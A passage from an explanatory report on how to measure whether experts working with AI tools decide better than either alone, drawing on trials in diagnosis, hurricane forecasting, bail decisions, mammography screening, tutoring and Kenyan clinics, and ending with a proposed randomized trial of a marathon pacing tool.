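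The results varied greatly between experiments, so the average doesn't reliably predict how any particular tool will perform. The studies ended in mid-2023, and AI systems have since overtaken people on many more tasks. If the reversal still holds, expert and system together should now beat either alone less often.

### Gains from right advice, losses from wrong advice

Some pairs in these studies did beat both the person and the AI working alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalyses the three tasks used by Bansal and colleagues, two of which involved judging the sentiment of a text and one of which used the law school admission questions described earlier. It compares each pair with an ideal pair that takes the AI's answer whenever the AI is right and otherwise gives the answer a person would give alone.

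| Task | People alone | AI alone | Pair | Ideal pair (approximate) | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentiment task | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | 97% | 38% |
| Second sentiment task | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 98% | 36% |
| Law school questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 85% | 21% |

When the AI was right, people working with it outscored people alone by 6.3, 11.3 and 24.7 percentage points, depending on the task. On all 23 questions the AI got wrong, people working with it did worse than people alone, by an average of roughly 11 to 14 points depending on the task. They still scored higher overall because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

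All three pairs did better than either the expert or the AI alone, but they missed most of the gain an ideal pair would have achieved. No real pair could match that ideal, which always knows when the AI is right. Still, reporting only that a pair beat both the expert and the AI can leave out how much of the possible gain it missed.

Because there were so few wrong answers, the result may also depend on which questions the researchers picked. When *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* accounts for this, complementarity still holds for both sentiment tasks, but the evidence is too weak to expect that it would hold on a new set of law school questions.

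### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the average result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no way to learn when the AI was right. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten of the 74 papers included feedback on outcomes. They reanalyzed all 74 papers, comparing each human–AI pair with the better of the two working alone, as the original analysis had.

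| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies with explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Explanations may have done little in most experiments because people need feedback on outcomes to interpret them. A coach who sees that a prediction rests mainly on a half-marathon time can't tell at first whether that makes it more or less reliable. After seeing the results of 50 races, the coach may have noticed that such predictions are too fast for runners who train very little. In studies that gave feedback without explanations, the feedback made no clear difference.

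The evidence is thin, though. Only 24 results came from studies with both explanations and feedback, and the interval for their effect includes zero. The difference between explanations with and without feedback is better supported, but the interval around the estimate of 0.60 runs from 0 to 0.94. None of the studies assigned feedback at random. Researchers can give immediate feedback most easily on tasks with clear answers, and people may find it easier to judge advice on those tasks even without feedback. The pattern remained when Berger and colleagues checked the characteristics recorded in the original analysis, but unrecorded differences could still explain it.

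The analysis could also understate the effect of feedback, because most studies reported only average performance, which mixes early attempts with later ones. Using case-by-case data from three studies, Berger and colleagues found that participants came to agree more with a stronger AI when they had informative signals to learn from.

People who learn to agree with a stronger AI get closer to the AI's score, but to beat it they have to learn which recommendations to reject. Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random and found that people learned from it how accurate an assistant had been, but not how to spot its mistakes. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help less when it is late and noisy, as it is for marathon coaches.

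### Diagnosis by doctors and AI

Physicians who use a stronger system can still do worse than the system alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 US physicians worked on up to six written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only ordinary reference sources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians and GPT-4 worked from the same written cases, so the physicians' lower scores can't be explained by their acting on information that GPT-4 lacked.

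GPT-4 is now an old model, and doctors have since used AI better. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the system clearly helped the clinicians, but they still scored slightly below the system alone, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own.

More recent comparisons often don't test the expert and the system together. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) points out that the model worked from text alone, while a doctor at the bedside also uses images, sounds and nonverbal cues. That extra information, such as seeing that a patient is turning grey, could make a doctor and the model together more accurate than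 the model alone.

Microsoft's study of October 2026 found a much wider gap. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that challenge one another's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system scored 83% on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

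In this study, the system and the physicians worked on the same cases, but information arrived in steps and they had to decide what to ask and which tests to order. They could therefore reach their diagnoses with different facts. This is a fair way to compare how well they investigate, but it can't show whether the physicians would have done as well as the system with the same test results. The physicians were also generalists working alone, whereas many would normally refer such a case to a specialist.

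The study didn't test physicians working with MAI-DxO, so it doesn't directly show whether the two together would beat either alone. But the scores suggest that this would be hard. If the errors of the system and the physicians were independent, only the physician would be right in about 6% of the difficult cases, and only the system in about 53%. Even a physician who never abandoned a right answer would have to accept the system's advice in at least 89% of the cases where only the system was right to do better than the system alone. The two probably fail on the same difficult cases more often than independence implies, which would make it even harder to beat the system.

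Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones. Unless some physicians also see the system's assessment before deciding, this study also won't show whether physicians and the system together beat either alone. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* describes a more useful design, in which 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone, a language model diagnosed the same cases, and the physicians then reconsidered all 40 with the model's suggestions. The physicians did both rounds on the same day, so another group would have to reconsider the cases without the model to show how much physicians gain just from a second look.

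### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting has a public record of experts working with a stronger system. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center began incorporating Google DeepMind's model into its official forecasts in 2025. Comparing those forecasts with the model's own shows whether the forecasters add accuracy.

Forecasters working with models don't seem to predict storm tracks better than the best model alone. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) ranks DeepMind's model first for the 2025 Atlantic season and the official forecast second. A corrected blend of the best physics-based models, the kind of guidance forecasters had relied on most, came third. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* reports that a National Hurricane Center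 review found DeepMind's model also beat the official forecast in the eastern Pacific at 48 to 120 hours ahead.

Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that the model was still predicting tracks better than the official forecast up to early September 2026, by as much as 30% five days ahead, but was only about as accurate on storm strength. In October it correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially predicted Louisiana, though a single storm is weak evidence.

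The comparison is fair only if forecasters could see the model's prediction before their deadline. A model run that finishes later may use newer observations, which would give it an advantage unrelated to skill. The center's review therefore uses a version called GDMI, whose final letter marks an earlier run shifted forward to the time of the official forecast. The 2026 figures need the same adjustment to test the forecasters' judgement.

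Forecasters may also have been slow to trust a new model. They had relied on blends of physics-based models for decades and had good reason not to abandon them after a few storms. Giving DeepMind's model partial weight would produce a forecast between its own and the blend's. But if the model's errors are 30% smaller at five days, the averaging rule suggests that mixing in another forecast helps only when the correlation between the two forecasts' errors is below about 0.7. The correlation could easily be higher, because both forecasts are for the same storm and use much the same observations.

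Forecasters want their forecasts to be both accurate and trusted. If a storm's predicted landfall jumps from Louisiana to Florida and back within a day, people may stop listening, so a forecaster might reasonably move the official track more slowly than the model's. That could lower the forecast's measured accuracy somewhat but still persuade more people to leave in time.

The record also lacks official forecasts made without DeepMind's model for the same storms, so it can't show how much the model has helped the forecasters. The center could find out by having some forecasters draw a track before they see the model's, then scoring that track, the model's and the official one against the storm's actual path.

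## Measuring results instead of satisfaction

Forecasters can compare a predicted hurricane track with the storm's actual path, but many organisations judge a tool by asking the people who use it. An endpoint is the quantity a study measures to decide whether assistance worked, and users' opinions are one example. The table ranks seven endpoints from weakest to strongest, using the example of a running club that gives its coaches a pacing tool.

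| Endpoint | What the club observes | How it could improve while the next one doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Coaches enjoy using the tool | Clearer charts please coaches who still doubt the predictions |
| Stated trust | Coaches say they believe the tool | A famous runner endorses it, but coaches comparing unlabelled plans don't pick its plans more often |
| Blind preference | Coaches pick the tool's plans without knowing their source | Coaches admire the plans but keep setting their own |
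| Agreement | Coaches' decisions match the recommendations | Coaches follow more wrong advice as well as more right advice |
| Accuracy on test cases | Coaches judge old races better with the tool | At work, the prediction arrives after the coach has already told the runner a pace |
| Quality of real decisions | Independent coaches rate the actual race plans more highly | Runners ignore the plans |
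| Results | Runners finish faster | |

The TacticAI case study, for example, measured experts' preferences but not results.

A strong endpoint can improve even when weaker ones don't. Cognitive forcing, for instance, reduced over-reliance even though participants disliked it. Ratings are still worth collecting because they are easy to gather and available long before runners' results.

### When ratings and substitute tasks mislead

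*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people's opinions of an AI system predict how well they decide with it. It also tested a common shortcut, the proxy task, in which participants predict the AI's decision instead of making the decision themselves.

The participants, lay people recruited online, looked at photographs of 24 meals. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In a separate experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them received both the AI's recommendations and explanations.

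| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by, in the proxy task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by, in the real task | 37% | 63% |
| Trusted more by, in the real task | 35% | 65% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer who relied on the proxy task would have chosen to show similar meals, while one who asked people doing the real task would have chosen the list of ingredients. But people shown the list caught fewer of the AI's errors than people shown similar meals. Overall accuracy was about the same with either explanation because the AI was usually right. Taking the percentages at face value, the list would lead to better decisions only if the AI were right more than 83% of the time.

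The proxy task probably misled because participants had to study the explanations to do it, whereas people making their own decisions could skip them. Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. They suspect that talking made the participants think harder about the explanations. Eleven people are too few to confirm this, but think-aloud sessions with coaches call for caution, because coaches may check a tool more carefully with a researcher listening than they do alone.

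### What each design can show

The simplest trustworthy comparison is to have experts judge the same past cases with and without help, as Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists did. Because the cases and experts are the same in both conditions, case difficulty and expert skill can't explain a difference in results. Researchers have to leave enough time between readings for experts to forget the cases, or vary whether experts judge them with or without help first. But the comparison shows only how well experts do on cases that researchers picked, usually without the private knowledge or time pressure they would have at work.

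Measuring decisions at work requires a randomized trial, and researchers have to choose what to randomize.

| Unit | What the comparison shows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | How seeing a recommendation changes an expert's decision | The same expert works with and without the tool, and may carry habits from one to the other |
| Experts | How having the tool changes an expert's work, including what they learn from it | Colleagues may share what they learn, and a few unusual experts can sway the result |
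| Sites | How introducing the tool changes a whole clinic or club | The trial needs many sites |

Researchers call it spillover when the tool affects cases that were supposed to go without it. Suppose a coach sees the tool's advice for half of her runners, notices that it always recommends a slow start for first-timers, and begins telling all her first-timers to start slowly. If the advice saves three minutes for the runners whose advice she sees, and what she learned from it saves one minute for the rest, the trial will show a benefit of only two minutes. Spillover can also exaggerate a benefit. If she stops reading training logs because the tool usually does it for her, her other runners will do worse and the tool will look better than it is.

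When the decision affects the outcome, researchers need a system-alone arm to find out whether the expert adds anything to the system. In this group of cases, the system's recommendation takes effect without an expert's judgement. Such an arm is often illegal or unethical.

A decision can also prevent researchers from observing the outcomes they need, which they call the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge follows a tool's recommendation to detain the ten riskiest of 100 people. The rearrest rate among those released will fall, even if eight of the ten would have stayed out of trouble. Researchers can't observe those eight mistakes because the people were never released.

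### Risk scores in a Wisconsin court

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), faced spillover, missing outcomes and the lack of a system-alone arm. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date and of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. A formula then turns these scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

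Court staff calculated the scores in every case, but gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors couldn't influence the case numbers, so the assignment was effectively random. The judge always had a police officer's account of the incident, and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. The early analyses cover the first case of each of 1,891 people.

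| | Score hidden (943 people) | Score shown (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| No cash bail and no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for comparing the judge's errors with and without the score. It counts two kinds of error: releasing someone without bail who then commits a crime, and demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The table shows the first kind directly but can't show the second.

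Randomization solves this problem. The share of people who would stay out of trouble without bail should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Some of these people got no bail, and the rest got needless bail. If the score raises the share who got no bail by 0.7 points, it must lower the share who got needless bail by the same amount. So

change in errors = change in "no bail, new crime" − change in "no bail, no new crime".

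Here that is a fall of 1.1 points minus a rise of 0.7, or just under two fewer errors per 100 cases. Chance could easily explain this, since the 95% interval on these raw counts runs from about nine fewer errors per 100 cases to about six more. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between the people in each group and also found no significant improvement.

The trial had no arm in which the score alone decided, but the researchers knew what it recommended in every case. When the judge and the score agree, they make the same errors. When the score recommended bail and the judge didn't impose it, the person's later behaviour shows which was right. This is unknown only when the judge imposed bail against the score's recommendation, which happened in about 9% of the cases where the score was hidden. Assuming the score was right in all of these cases, and then wrong in all of them,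 gives the best and worst results it could have had. Combining the cases where the judge saw the score with those where it was hidden narrows this range.

Even so, the range showed that the score alone would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did, with no clear difference in how many new crimes it missed. In the version published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge is clearly preferable to the score if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. Llama 3, an older language model that they gave the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

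The scores may still have affected decisions made without them, because the same judge decided cases with and without the printout. The researchers assumed that seeing a score in one case didn't affect the next, and made this more plausible by using only each defendant's first case. This rules out any influence from remembering a defendant's earlier score, but the judge could still have gradually learned what counts against defendants in the formula. If so, the judge's decisions without the printout should have moved closer to the score over the months, which researchers could check.

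The judge did pay some attention to the score, agreeing with its recommendation in 76% of cases when it was shown and 70% when it was hidden. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found the same modest shift across the whole trial. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. The lawyers on both sides could also see the score, so their arguments may have caused some of this shift.

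None of this changed the results. People committed new crimes in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, and the researchers found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. They suggest that the score was poor at separating high risks from low ones, and that bail had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of people would behave badly without bail but well with it. If the score changed 6% of decisions, and 5% of those people respond to bail, the score would change the outcome in about three cases out of every 1,000.

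That estimate also makes the definition of an error less convincing. Ben-Michael and colleagues count bail as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime without it, including people who would commit one even with bail. A tool could therefore make judges more accurate by this measure without preventing any crime. The lack of benefit in Dane County doesn't seem unusual. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

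### An AI that decides how many people read a scan

Breast screening trials can measure interval cancers, an outcome much closer to patients' health. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear scan but before the next round of screening, and they tend to be aggressive. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the trial's main result.

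In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, an AI system first rated each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read each scan rated 1 to 9, and two read each scan rated 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

| | Ordinary screening | Screening with AI |
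|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set out to show that AI didn't make the rate more than 20% worse, and the upper limit, an 18% increase, just meets that standard. The trial doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers. It would have needed about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true fall of 12%.

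AI-supported screening found more cancers, but it is less clear how much this helped patients. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Together with the shares in the table, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is 76 more cancers found, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 might have appeared after the two-year follow-up, and finding those early could save lives, but others might never have caused harm. Counting deaths would help settle this but would take much longer.

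Lund University also reports that the AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Since there is no sign of worse results for patients, a hospital short of radiologists has a strong reason to adopt the whole arrangement.

The AI determined how many radiologists read each scan, so the trial compares two ways of organising screening and isn't evidence that the radiologists' trust was well calibrated. The extra cancers might have been detected because of the AI's marks, its risk ratings or radiologists having more time for suspicious scans. The published endpoints don't show how often radiologists rejected the AI's wrong marks. Calculating RAIR and RSR would require recording each radiologist's judgement before the marks appeared. A third group, in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's marks, would help separate the effect of the marks from that of the new workflow.

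### Suggestions for tutors

In tutoring, nobody can list the right decisions in advance, but pupils' tests can measure the results. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 783 professional tutors to work with or without a tool that suggests replies to pupils' mistakes. They taught maths by text chat to 1,013 pupils in a US school district. Tutors with the tool could click a button to get three suggestions, then edit or ignore them. The study measured whether pupils passed an "exit ticket", a short test at the end of each lesson.

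Pupils passed in 66% of sessions when their tutor had the tool and 62% when the tutor didn't. The researchers estimate that actually using the tool raised the pass rate by 14 points, which implies that tutors who had it used it in fewer than a third of their sessions. Among the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65% for those with the tool and 56% for those without it. Tutors with the tool also asked pupils to explain their thinking more often and gave generic praise less often.

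A satisfaction survey would have missed this benefit. Pupils rated sessions about 4.8 out of 5 whether or not the tutor had the tool. Those ratings were already so high that even a much better lesson could hardly have raised them.

The tool had no significant effect on end-of-year maths scores, which the researchers had originally planned as their main endpoint. The platform matched pupils with whichever tutor was free, so during the two-month trial most pupils worked both with tutors who had the tool and with tutors who didn't. Randomizing tutors was therefore well suited to measuring the tool's effect on exit tickets, which each belong to a single session, but poorly suited to measuring learning that builds up over many sessions.

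The lack of an effect on year-end scores is therefore weak evidence against the tool, but passing a test minutes after a lesson does little to show that pupils will remember the material. The researchers roughly estimate that a full year with the tool might raise maths scores by 0.024 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 51st.

### Error alerts in Kenyan clinics

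Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested AI Consult, a tool that looks for clinicians' mistakes during a patient's visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes and show a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but could leave their decision unchanged.

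Penda randomized clinicians within each clinic, so that 57 had the tool and 49 didn't. For those without it, the tool ran in "shadow mode", recording alerts without showing them. This lets researchers see what clinicians do unaided in the cases where the tool would have shown an alert.

A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer in every 14 visits.

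The clinicians were even more positive. All who answered a survey said the tool improved the care they gave, and 75% called the effect substantial. When staff phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. That difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. Reliably detecting a difference this small would take about 24,000 answers in each group, roughly three times as many as Penda had. The patients' answers are consistent with a useful benefit or none, and we can't tell which from the clinicians' enthusiasm.

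The doctors' ratings are stronger evidence, but the doctors rated written records, not the visits themselves. AI Consult also prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes. A clinician who is reminded to write down a symptom they had already asked about will get a better rating without having changed the patient's care. Errors in taking the patient's history fell the most, by 32%, which fits this explanation. But better notes can't easily explain why clinicians also prescribed fewer inappropriate medicines.

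In the first month, clinicians with the tool left serious alerts unresolved only slightly less often than colleagues without it would have. The tool's effect grew after Penda appointed enthusiastic clinicians to coach others and showed everyone with the tool how their record compared with their peers'. The study therefore measures the combined effect of the tool and the campaign to use it, and a clinic that only installed the software might see less benefit. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the records, although those doctors couldn't tell which clinicians had the tool.

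The timing of the alerts also mattered. In early tests, some appeared after the clinician had explained the next steps to the patient, and clinicians found it awkward to take back their advice. An experiment on written cases would probably not reveal this problem.

During the study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, apparently because they were learning to avoid mistakes before the tool flagged them. If Penda had randomized visits instead of clinicians, the clinicians would have applied what they had learned in visits without alerts too, and the study would have underestimated the tool's benefit.

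### A trial with coaches

The same risk of spillover is a reason to randomize coaches rather than runners when testing a marathon pacing tool. Researchers could recruit one coach per club, so that colleagues don't share the tool's advice, and enrol ten runners per coach before anyone knows which group the coach will join. All the runners would enter the same few races, so that a hot day affects every group.

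Each coach would write down a pace for all ten runners before seeing any recommendation, and the tool would run in shadow mode for everyone. Researchers would then divide the coaches into three groups.

| Group | What happens after the coach writes a first plan | Plan the runner follows |
|---|---|---|
| Coach alone | The coach reconsiders without the tool | Coach's final plan |
| Coach with tool | The coach sees the recommendation and reconsiders | Coach's final plan |
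| Tool alone | The coach checks only for danger, such as a recent fever | Tool's plan, unless it is unsafe |

In every group, the coach would give the runner the plan without saying who made it, because runners might try harder if they knew it came from a computer or from a coach they admire.

The main endpoint would be each runner's finish time compared with a prediction that researchers calculate with a fixed formula before the trial begins. They would also have to decide in advance how to treat runners who drop out. Suppose a tool sets such a fast pace that the five slowest of 100 runners give up. The average finish time would improve even though nobody ran faster. To avoid counting this as an improvement, researchers could rank all 100 runners by how well they did against their predictions and place those who dropped out last.

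Detecting an average improvement of two minutes would take about 250 runners in each group, as calculated earlier, before allowing for similarities between runners who share a coach. To allow for these, researchers multiply this number by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of runners per coach and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten runners per coach and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45. Each group would need about 363 runners and 37 coaches. The difference between a coach with the tool and the tool alone may be smaller, perhaps one minute, and detecting that would take four times as many.

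The researchers could use the first plans and shadow mode to reduce these numbers. If the coach and the tool recommend nearly the same pace for a runner, it hardly matters which plan the runner follows. Suppose they differ noticeably for four runners in ten. An average difference of one minute across all runners would then come from an average difference of 2.5 minutes among those four. If the researchers compared only these runners, they would need about 185 of them in each group, from about 46 coaches. Allowing for people who leave, they would recruit 50 coaches per group, for a total of 150 coaches and 1,500 runners.

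Asking the coaches whether the tool helped would add almost nothing to the cost. Comparing their answers with their runners' times would show whether coaches can tell when a tool makes their runners faster.
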